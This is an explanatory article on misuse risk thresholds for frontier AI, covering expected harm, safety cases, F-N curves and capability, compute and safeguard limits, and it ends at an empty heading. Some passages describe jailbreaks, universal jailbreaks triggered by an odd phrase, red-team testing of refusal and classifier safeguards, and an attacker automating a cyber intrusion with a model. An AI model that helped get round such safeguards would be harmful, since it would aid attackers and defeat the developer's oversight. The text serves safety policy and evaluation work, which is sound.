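# Risk thresholds for the misuse of AI systems

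## Misuse of AI systems and the decision to release one

A misuse risk threshold is a limit on the expected harm an AI system may add to the world through people who use it to do damage. A developer or regulator sets the limit in advance. A developer that follows it releases a system only if the estimated risk is below the limit, and repairs or withdraws the system if the estimate later rises too high. Regulators in the nuclear, aviation, maritime and space industries already use such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on that practice to ask how AI companies should make "go/no-go decisions", such as whether to release a model. The paper points out that a company making such a decision accepts some level of risk, whether or not it quantifies that risk.

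The systems discussed here are general-purpose models, the kind behind chat assistants, which can write software, explain a chemistry paper and draft a letter. The most capable are called "frontier" models. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of such a system to cause harm. If an assistant gives a trusting patient bad medical advice, that is a malfunction and calls for other remedies. Most known misuse is fairly ordinary crime. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery of people who did not consent, and notes that the large developers' safety policies give some of these harms little attention.

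Those policies deal mainly with harm that is much rarer and much larger. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, indicate a scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Very few people want to cause such harm. But according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and even a tiny fraction of them could be many people.

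### The harms that developers watch for

Most developers list biological and chemical weapons first among misuse risks. A general-purpose model can help someone make such a weapon by gathering and interpreting information scattered across the internet, and by helping when they get stuck. Some of that help used to come only from hands-on laboratory experience. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

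It is much less clear how much this raises the real danger. A would-be attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult hands-on work, and some experts think these barriers matter more than a lack of knowledge. An experiment in which novices try to make a weapon with and without an AI model would conflict with national security law and the weapons conventions, so researchers test people on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Early trials found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and used models that are now outdated. A later trial found that models without safeguards gave substantial help compared with internet access alone.

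Developers have had to make release decisions under this uncertainty. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 had not shown that the model crossed the company's risk threshold for such weapons, but the company could not rule it out, so it released the model in 2025 with stronger safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution that year with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking.

In cyber misuse, a person uses a model to break into computer systems, steal data or disable infrastructure. The evidence comes from real attacks as well as tests. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

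Misuse is hard for developers to deal with because the same ability can serve both good and bad users. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a software security competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs. Such a list can help defenders repair the programs or attackers break into them, and both may make the same request to get it. Similarly, a model that can troubleshoot work on a virus is also useful to people developing vaccines. A developer that blocks every question about malware or pathogens will turn away many people whose work improves safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions in cybersecurity can hold back defenders.

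Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or remove it later by training the model to "unlearn" a subject. Both methods are in use, but unlearning has proved fragile, and both can remove knowledge that legitimate users need. Developers therefore tend to leave much of the ability in place and try to control who can use it.

### Safeguards on a hosted assistant

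A developer can control misuse most easily when the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the developer's own computers and users reach it over the internet. Every request then passes through the developer's systems. With an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run privately, the developer cannot monitor requests, ban users or recall copies that people have downloaded.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives the fullest worked example of safeguards on a hosted assistant. Its lead authors worked at Redwood Research, the MATS programme and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The developer in the example is hypothetical, but Clymer and colleagues chose safeguards that they expected leading companies to use.

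New users of the assistant must first prove their identity, so that someone who loses an account cannot simply open another. A separate program called an input classifier then checks each request, and blocks and logs any that looks harmful. Requests that get through reach the model, which has had refusal training to teach it to decline those that might help someone cause large-scale harm. An output classifier then reads the request and the answer together and blocks the answer if it would give dangerous help.

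Repeated suspicious requests in the logs lead to a temporary suspension for the user, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, a staff member reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

The developer also keeps looking for weaknesses. It pays a bounty to people who report ways round the safeguards, and buys such methods on black markets at prices an amateur attacker might pay. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the weaknesses it has found. Clymer and colleagues call this vulnerability patching. It matters for the idea of a threshold because it changes the strength of the safeguards after release. The safeguards can also become weaker if someone finds a weakness before the developer does.

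A jailbreak gets a safeguarded model to give help that it should refuse. Many jailbreaks work only for a particular question, so a person with a long series of questions has to find a new jailbreak for each one. A universal jailbreak is far more serious. Clymer and colleagues define it as a method, automatic or trivially easy to carry out by hand, that turns any question into an input that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give. Whoever has one can use the model more or less as if it had no refusal training or filters. Even a hobbyist with no bad intentions might post the method online, making it available to everyone, including people who could never have found it themselves.

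To learn how strong the safeguards are before that happens, developers hire red teams to try to defeat them. Clymer and colleagues propose that specialists write a set of harmful requests and the red team try to get useful answers to them from the protected assistant. The developer would record how long this takes and use the times in its estimate of risk. The reliability of that estimate depends heavily on whether the red team really tries. A red-teamer who owns shares in the company has a reason to fail, since failure clears the product for sale, so Clymer and colleagues would hire outsiders with no such stake and pay them bonuses for defeating the safeguards.

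A red team that finds nothing may have had too little time, money or access, and Bengio and colleagues caution that the absence of discovered flaws does not show that the risk is low. They reported that, as of early 2026, attacks on safeguards succeeded less often than before but still at a relatively high rate. After release, the people probing the system also far outnumber any red team, so Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue for as long as the assistant is available.

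### Risk, expected harm and safety cases

If no safeguard is perfect, a developer that waits for zero risk will never release a capable model. It has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which requires a way to quantify risk. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Expected harm expresses this combination as a single number, calculated by multiplying the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results.

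As a hypothetical example, suppose that in each year an AI assistant is available, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people and a 1 in 50 chance of one that kills 100. The expected harm is 12 deaths a year, 10 from the larger attack and 2 from the smaller. This is an average over all possible outcomes, and in most years nobody would die. Most of the expected harm comes from the less likely attack, which is one reason developers pay so much attention to unlikely disasters.

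Some of that harm might have come about anyway. If the chances without the assistant would have been 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100, the expected harm would have been 6 deaths a year, and the assistant adds the other 6. This difference is the added risk. A developer with a limit of 10 added deaths a year could release the assistant, and a developer with a limit of 5 could not. (The limit has other parts besides the number, such as the kind of harm it counts and the period it covers.)

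These probabilities cannot be measured directly, so the developer must argue for them. In dangerous industries, such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues describe as an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer states an objective, breaks it down into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. In one of their examples, the objective is that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The burden of proof lies on the developer, so the reader should assume that the system is unsafe until convinced by the argument. Ideally, an independent reviewer examines the case before it goes to the decision-maker, which might be the company's board or a regulator.

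Safety cases spread through industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown safety by following design rules, which critics said gave companies little reason to think about whether the whole system was safe. Critics of safety cases say that they are very hard to write or review well, and that a bad one gives false comfort. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

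A developer can make a short argument for releasing a weak model by showing through tests that it could not seriously help an attacker even if it answered every request. Clymer and colleagues consider the harder situation, in which tests have shown that the model would give meaningful help without safeguards. The argument for release then depends largely on the safeguards.

### How thresholds entered AI policy

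Starting in September 2023, several AI companies voluntarily published safety policies for severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research non-profit METR. Also in 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular protective measures at each threshold, and be ready to pause if those measures were not in place.

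At the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archive copy). They also promised to deploy a system only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy it at all. At the close of the summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*).

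These commitments were voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed them in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but added that regulation would have to accompany them. The text allowed companies to define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, so a company could honour the commitment without stating how much expected harm it would accept. Bengio and colleagues found that the companies' published frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold.

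By METR's count, four more companies had joined by March 2025 and twelve had published a safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had complied. A company that copied every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

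Clymer and colleagues try to close part of this gap by showing how a developer could get from red-team results to a release decision. Their hypothetical developer converts the verbal risk levels in its safety framework into a number, T, such as deaths per year or the amount of financial damage, and then argues that the assistant stays below it. They word the conclusion both as a claim that the assistant "does not pose risk above a certain level" and as a claim that it does not increase risk above T. The second wording fits their calculation better, because the calculation subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. Before release and for as long as the assistant remains available, the developer therefore has to defend the claim that the assistant, given its safeguards, does not add expected large-scale harm above T.

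## What a misuse risk threshold states

T is a number, which sets no limit by itself. "No more than 50" could mean deaths or billions of dollars, in a year or over the life of a product, in one country or everywhere. A usable threshold might read (with invented figures): "With its safeguards in place, the assistant must add no more than 50 expected deaths a year worldwide, compared with a world in which nobody had deployed it. This limit covers only deaths from biological or chemical attacks that each kill at least 1,000 people and in which the attacker used the assistant." Each phrase is a choice, and a developer can bring a system under the limit by changing one of them without making anyone safer.

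### The harm that counts

Koessler and colleagues start with the type of risk, a group of scenarios that share an origin or a kind of harm. A developer might set one limit for deaths from every cause, or separate limits for deaths from biological attacks, chemical attacks and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Clymer and colleagues set their limit on a class of risks but calculate the risk for only one route within it, in which the attackers are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The calculation leaves out trained specialists and well-funded groups. The developer must therefore use experts' reading of the capability tests to argue separately that the assistant would not help those people cause harm of the same class.

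For each route, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm of a successful one. It does this with and without AI, then adds up the differences over all the routes. The total therefore leaves out any route missing from the list, however dangerous that route is.

Deaths are the simplest unit, but a threshold that counts people must still define whom it counts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, counts casualties. Wilde (2019), in *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort*, defines a casualty as anyone who suffers a serious injury or worse. Financial damage is harder to define. Anterola and colleagues put the world's yearly damage from cybercrime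 at $500 billion, an estimate that includes spending on defence and leaves out stolen intellectual property. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth as much. A developer that promised to add no more than 1% to cybercrime damage could therefore be setting a limit of $5 billion or $166 million, depending on which figure it used.

Koessler and colleagues would avoid such percentages altogether. Where people already cause a harm without AI, they usually prefer a limit on the increase in risk to a limit on the total. But they want the increase in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. (A limit on the increase also needs a baseline, which is a difficult choice in its own right.)

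A developer can also set a threshold on the probability of an event instead of an amount of harm. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the example of at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They propose this as a short-term solution for harms that are hard to quantify. Koessler and colleagues point out that the chance of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the deaths that follow from it, but that it is harder to say what chance is acceptable. For example, a 10% chance of damage to critical infrastructure might be tolerable if the damage is a substation failing for an afternoon, but would be far too high if it is a national blackout.

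### Expected harm and the chance of a disaster

The developer also has to choose whether to limit expected harm, as Clymer and colleagues do, or the probability of a disaster above a given size. Buhl and colleagues use the second kind of limit in their example objective, which is a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

Two assistants could each cause 100 expected deaths a year in different ways. With the first, an attack that kills 100 people is nearly certain every year. With the second, almost every year passes without a death, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses it to kill 100,000 people. A limit on expected harm does not distinguish between them. A developer could release both if its T were 150, but neither if it were 50.

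Suppose instead that the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people or more. The yearly-attack assistant meets it easily, while the rare-disaster assistant exceeds it tenfold. This limit seems better for anyone mainly worried about catastrophe, but under it the number of deaths matters only in whether it reaches 10,000. The yearly attacks could grow from 100 deaths to 9,000 and the assistant would still comply. A 1 in 20,000 chance of 10 million deaths would also count the same as a 1 in 20,000 chance of 10,000 deaths.

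A developer can also learn less from experience with the rare-disaster assistant. The other assistant's yearly attacks would show up in the first year or two, but the rare-disaster assistant has a 99% chance of causing no deaths in ten years, so a decade without deaths would provide almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right.

The two forms are easy to confuse. Campos and colleagues recommend a limit on probability multiplied by severity, but their example, "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year", taken literally, limits a probability. If X is 1 and Y is 100, the product is $1 million a year. A system with a 0.5% annual chance of a $1 billion loss would satisfy the literal wording, although its expected loss is $5 million a year.

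Regulators who care about both the average number of deaths and the risk of disasters often use an F-N curve, which gives, for every number of deaths N, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A chart from the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department shows such curves for a facility labelled OWTF 2. Its axes run from 1 to 10,000 deaths and from one accident in a hundred years to one in a billion years. The chart has regions of acceptable and unacceptable risk, and a region in between where the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It also gives the expected deaths for each curve, which are 6.42 × 10⁻⁶ per year without the developments then proposed and 8.48 × 10⁻⁶ per year with them.

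For the yearly-attack assistant, the curve is flat at one attack a year from N = 1 to N = 100 and then drops to zero. For the rare-disaster assistant, it is flat at one attack in a thousand years and extends to N = 100,000. Adding up a curve's height at every N gives the expected number of deaths per year. This is 100 for both assistants (1 × 100 and 0.001 × 100,000), even though their curves differ greatly in height and length.

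A regulator can draw the limit on the same chart. Suppose attacks that kill N people or more may happen at most 1/N times a year, which means once in ten years for 10 deaths and once in 10,000 years for 10,000 deaths. At 10 deaths, the yearly-attack assistant exceeds the limit tenfold and the rare-disaster assistant is well under it. At 10,000 deaths, the rare-disaster assistant exceeds the limit tenfold and the yearly-attack assistant does not appear on the chart. Neither assistant meets the limit, but the developer can see which size of attack to work on. The limit also caps the average number of deaths per year. An assistant exactly at the limit for every size up to 100,000 deaths would cause about 12 expected deaths a year.

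Under this line, an attack that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare. According to Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012), one scenario with 10 deaths usually seems less tolerable than ten scenarios with one death each. A regulator who agrees can make the line steeper, so that the deadlier attack has to be more than ten times as rare.

Koessler and colleagues found that, for deaths, regulators use several pairs of likelihood and severity, as such a curve does, much more often than a single expected value. An AI developer who wanted to follow them would have few records to draw on and would have to calculate the upper end of the curve. Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels* describes the same problem in nuclear power. The American curves for other human-caused disasters are based on real events, but the curve for nuclear plants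 is calculated, because no nuclear accident in the country had killed 100 or 1,000 people.

The FAA has dealt with the weakness of an average in another way. Its launch rules limit expected casualties, and a crash on a major city adds little to that figure if the crash is improbable enough. Wilde describes a 2019 proposal to keep this limit and add a second measure, conditional expected casualties, which is the number of casualties to expect if the failure happens. Where that number is high, the operator must be able to end the flight of a stray rocket or use some other safeguard. For the two assistants, the conditional figures would be 100 and 100,000 deaths. Nobody could set T by this measure alone, since it ignores how likely the attack is, but a developer could still use it to decide where to require extra safeguards, whatever the average.

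### When one risk becomes several

The FAA's launch limits also show that when a regulator divides up a risk, a more dangerous activity can comply while a less dangerous one does not. The agency used to set separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch, each at 30 expected casualties per million launches. A launch with 29 per million from each hazard, or 87 in total, complied, but a launch with 35 per million from debris alone did not, although it was less than half as dangerous.

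The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 on the total. Koessler and colleagues note that the overall level stayed about the same, since the three limits of 30 in a million added up to 90 in a million. Because the figure is an average, it could mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person or a 1 in a million chance of injuring 100.

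Suppose a developer will accept a total of 60 expected deaths a year from biological misuse, and its staff assess three routes separately. If they compare each route with 60, the total can reach 180 while every route complies. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise stricter limits for narrower scopes. A limit of 20 per route keeps the total within 60, but the developer would then have to block a system with 25 expected deaths on one route and none on the others. A single limit on the sum avoids both problems, provided the estimates are good enough to add together. Separate limits are still useful because some risks have better data than others, and different government departments may hold the data.

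The 2025 safety case has a gap of this kind. In their outline, Clymer and colleagues claim that the assistant poses no risk in class X except through route Y. In the full version, they claim only that Y is the only way the assistant could raise the risk above T. This allows for other routes that are too small to exceed T by themselves. If route Y contributed 90% of T and another route contributed 20%, the total risk would exceed T even though neither route did alone. The conclusion therefore needs the stricter claim in the outline.

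A limit on the harm from a single incident measures risk differently from a limit on yearly harm. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on frontier AI, concern the risk that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Both specify a size of harm but no probability. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB-53 counts property damage from a single incident, whereas their own model adds up the harm over a year. A thousand extortion attacks that cost $2 million each would total $2 billion in a year, though no single attack would come near the legal figure. Conversely, a 1 in 10 chance each year of one $5 billion attack averages $500 million a year, half the legal figure, but the attack itself would cause five times that figure in damage.

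Similarly, a limit on each launch or system does not cap the total risk. The FAA limits the risk of each launch, so the yearly total grows with the number of launches. Wilde writes that the agency will review its limits periodically, partly for this reason. If T applied to each assistant separately, a company with four assistants could add almost four times T.

Separate limits can also leave some harm that neither covers. The 2016 rule set one limit for launch and another for re-entry, whereas a single limit had previously covered both for a mission by a returning vehicle. ACTA, a company that commented on the draft, pointed out that neither limit covered a vehicle that failed in orbit and later fell to earth out of control. The FAA agreed that it did not regulate that risk and explained that the law allowed it to license only deliberate re-entries.

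### Period, place and cause

A threshold that covers a shorter period needs a stricter limit to give the same protection. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year, so their figures are hard to compare at a glance. Campos and colleagues calculate that the American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is equivalent to one in about 114,155 years of flying by a single aircraft.

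For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month window might fit the business year, but they add that developing a biological weapon may take several years and would then fall outside the window. This can exclude a lot of harm. Suppose that 20 people a year begin an attempt with an AI assistant's help, each attempt takes two years, 1 in 1,000 succeeds, and a success kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is zero in the first 12 months after release but 200 deaths a year from the third year on.

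A developer can lengthen the window, but this makes the forecast harder. It can also count each attempt in the year it begins and include any harm that eventually follows. Clymer and colleagues do something similar. Their model uses each attempt's chance of success over all the time the attacker puts in, and expresses the result per year. In the example, that method would give 200 deaths a year from the day of release, which is a much better guide to whether the release was a good idea.

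The territory a threshold covers is easier to settle. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the risk to society within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think a threshold for AI may need to cover the whole world, because AI companies serve users everywhere and a cyberattack can hit any connected system. A limit that counted only deaths in the developer's country would leave out most of the people at risk.

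Rules on causation are difficult to write. Under the legal "but-for" test, a model is a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. An attacker might work in a laboratory for two years and use an AI assistant once, to correct the address on an order form. Without the correction, a vital delivery would have gone to the wrong place and the plan would have failed. The assistant therefore counts as a cause under the test, though hardly anyone would blame the attack on it. Koessler and colleagues warn that a bare but-for test would count an enormous number of such marginal contributions.

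One option they suggest is a threshold that covers only first-order effects, meaning harm that stems directly from the development, deployment or use of the system. This would exclude the harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI, but not the order form, because the attacker used the assistant directly. The word "materially" in the American laws comes closer to addressing the problem, but someone still has to decide what is material.

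The difficulty is smaller in a forecast of added risk than in court, because the developer does not have to attribute any particular attack to the assistant. The developer compares how often attacks would succeed with and without the assistant, and help with addresses hardly changes that frequency. Trivial help therefore adds little to the estimate unless a great many attackers receive it. The causation rule matters again after an attack, when people have to decide whether the harm counts against the developer's estimate.

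### From "high" to a number

A limit can express likelihood and severity as figures (quantitative), as ranges such as 1–5% and 10,000–100,000 deaths (semi-quantitative), or as words such as "likely" and "severe" (qualitative).

Even a quantitative limit needs a rule on precision. The FAA stated its launch limit to one significant figure, so an estimate of up to 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and complies. ACTA called the difference between 100 and 149 in a million real and significant, and said the new limit would in effect be 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA answered that the uncertainty was too large for the difference to be meaningful. Valid methods had put the chance of failure for one Delta II launch anywhere from under 2% to over 4%, even though the rocket had flown 227 times before. This uncertainty is a good reason to ignore the later digits, but it does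 not explain why the doubtful cases should pass. Under the limit of 90 in a million that ACTA had proposed, most of them would not have complied. Estimates of AI misuse have no comparable record behind them, so a developer has even more reason to decide in advance how it will treat an estimate close to T.

Semi-quantitative and qualitative limits usually take the form of a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. DNV's *Risk criteria* shows one with three rows and three columns. A matrix is quick to use, but a single cell can cover a very wide range of risk. For example, a cell for a 1–5% likelihood of 10,000–100,000 deaths covers expected harms from 100 to 5,000 deaths, so a developer could make a risk fifty times worse without moving it to another cell.

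Qualitative thresholds are less exact still. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely use them, but AI companies often do. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets the line at help sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Additional expected harm is the right quantity to limit, but the framework gives no figure for it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines "High" capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 0% on the criterion of stating its risk tolerance fully as severity multiplied by probability, because OpenAI had not attached a numerical probability to any of the risks.

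Regulators of chemical plants and similar sites have had comparable trouble with terms such as "worst case". *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a review of European practice by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, found that authorities who judge a site by reference accidents instead of probabilities generally do not assess the worst cases, partly because of this difficulty with terms.

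This is why the developer in the 2025 safety case has to turn its verbal levels into a number. Without safeguards, its assistant counts as "high" risk, and the developer wants to show that the safeguards reduce the risk to that of an unprotected system at some lower level. To compare the two, it needs a figure, T, for the boundary between the levels. If the developer judges, for example, that an unprotected system at the top of its "medium" level would add 50 expected deaths a year, the safeguarded assistant has to stay below 50.

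Clymer and colleagues show the levels and the figures side by side but give no method for converting one to the other. The word "high" doesn't determine a figure, so two people who accept the same framework could set T at 5 or at 500. A company must therefore convert the level to a figure before it has the red-team results, because afterwards it could pick whatever figure allowed the release.

The conversion is hardest where a company's levels describe what a model can do. The same ability may add a lot of expected harm or very little, depending on who can reach the model and how well prepared their targets are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most acceptance criteria in frontier AI describe what a model can do, and lists defining criteria that are meaningfully tied to harms as an unsolved problem.

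## Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and the limits in use

Developers and regulators set limits on four quantities to control misuse: the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and the risk itself. Only a limit on risk refers directly to harm. The other three are easier to measure, but each can stay within its limit while the expected harm rises, or exceed it while the expected harm is small.

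### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can forecast it before training starts and calculate it fairly precisely afterwards. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and mainly required developers to inform the government about the model, its security and its test results.

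Compute is a poor guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy" because it predicts only what a model can do, and a model's abilities are themselves a rough guide to risk. Compute also becomes a worse guide as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, gives the example of a developer that triples its compute while its algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as a ninefold increase in compute.

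With a threefold gain in efficiency, a model that used to take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train would take only 4 × 10²⁴. It would fall below the EU's threshold but be just as useful to an attacker. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer examination.

### Model capability

A capability threshold is an ability that, once an AI system has it, requires the developer to take extra safety measures. For example, Anthropic has a threshold for systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

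Developers test whether a model has reached a capability threshold by giving it tasks that require the capability. A high score is good evidence that the model has the capability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to get the model's best work. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's abilities. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

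OpenAI has proposed a more uniform measure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, the company wants the industry to agree on capability limits for superintelligent systems, based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so nobody outside can verify them. For misuse, perplexity has the further weakness that it is an average over many kinds of text, so a model that has become much better at virology and slightly worse at everything else might show no improvement.

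According to Koessler and colleagues, the risk depends crucially on how many people want to misuse the model and what resources they have. Even a perfect measurement of the model's ability would not show either.

### Safeguard performance

A limit on safeguard performance sets how often, or how easily, attackers may get past a model's protections. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring this by the model's score on a collection of jailbreaks before release and by the number of jailbroken interactions per month afterwards. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, for example, the company's model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, meaning requests on dangerous subjects that it is supposed to refuse.

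A developer can measure such a rate precisely on a fixed set of requests, but the rate may be a poor guide to what attackers can do. Two models could each answer 4 of 100 restricted requests. One might fail on four obscure subjects and refuse everything else, however the user asks. The other might fail whenever a request contains a certain odd phrase, which happened to occur in four of the test requests. Both would satisfy xAI's ceiling, but anyone who learned the phrase would have a universal jailbreak for the second. A developer can also lower the rate by adding test requests that any model would refuse.

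The rate at which safeguards fail also has no fixed relation to harm. If a model has no information that would help an attacker, its safeguards could fail half the time with almost no added risk. But a failure rate of 1 in 20 might be far too high for a model that could guide a novice through every step of making a weapon.

Anthropic sets some of its targets for safeguards as comparisons. The company plans to keep its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first version of its "Constitutional Classifiers", the programs that check requests and answers. Meeting this target would prevent a decline in robustness, but if attackers improve, equally robust filters could still let more attacks through.

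Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes another goal, completed in October 2026, of building an internal red-teaming method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined. The company compared its automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. A stronger red team helps a developer understand its weaknesses better, but the developer still needs a rule for how many are acceptable.

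### Deriving the other limits from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company use its risk threshold to help set its capability thresholds, and mainly rely on the capability thresholds for its decisions. The company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's abilities and other factors to harm. Finally, it looks for the level of ability at which the risk on those paths would exceed the risk threshold. Ideally, the risk model would contain every path, but Koessler and colleagues consider this extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology and suggest starting with a few key scenarios.

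The following example uses invented figures. A developer sets T at 50 added deaths a year. Twenty groups a year attempt a biological attack, with or without AI. Without AI, 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people, so the expected harm is 20 deaths a year. An assistant would reach T if it raised the expected harm to 70 deaths a year, which corresponds to a success rate of 3.5 in 10,000. The developer asks experts how well a model would have to score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to raise the success rate that far. If they answer 40%, that score becomes the capability threshold.

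Suppose the next model scores 60%. The experts think 11 in 10,000 attempts would succeed with its unrestricted help, causing 220 deaths a year, or 200 more than without AI. The model is well over the capability threshold, but the developer can still meet T if its safeguards keep the model's help from enough of the groups. If they keep it from 75% of the groups, the added harm is 50 deaths a year, which is just within the limit.

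Campos and colleagues build their framework on such pairs. In it, a key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as the test score, and a key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the protections work. They call the risk threshold the "risk tolerance". When the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator has to reach a corresponding level to keep the risk within the tolerance.

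Any two of the three values determine the third. In the example, if T is 50 and the model scores 60%, the safeguards must stop at least 75% of the groups. If the developer's best safeguards stop only 60% of the groups, it could keep T at 50 and release a weaker model that would add no more than 125 deaths a year without safeguards. To release the model it has, it would have to raise T to at least 80. Campos and colleagues observe that developers of frontier AI have few protections to choose from, so in practice they mostly have to adjust the model's capability.

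Their illustration, which they label fictional, concerns cyberattacks. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a collection of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The security level in this example measures how hard it is to steal the model. That is a sensible protection against a criminal group that wants its own copy, but it doesn't stop a customer from misusing the hosted version. To cover misuse by customers, the developer would have to add a second control indicator, such as the rate of successful jailbreaks.

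Converting a test score into a success rate for real attacks is the least certain step. Campos and colleagues propose having experts do this in a structured survey. One question might be which hacking task a model would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company. They concede that such links are still difficult to establish. If the experts in the biological example had said 30% or 50% instead of 40%, the capability threshold would have been different, and the test itself could not have shown which estimate was right.

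Companies have often set capability thresholds without considering how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that developers mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to the likelihood of that harm. They warn that this can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

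### When capability and risk move apart

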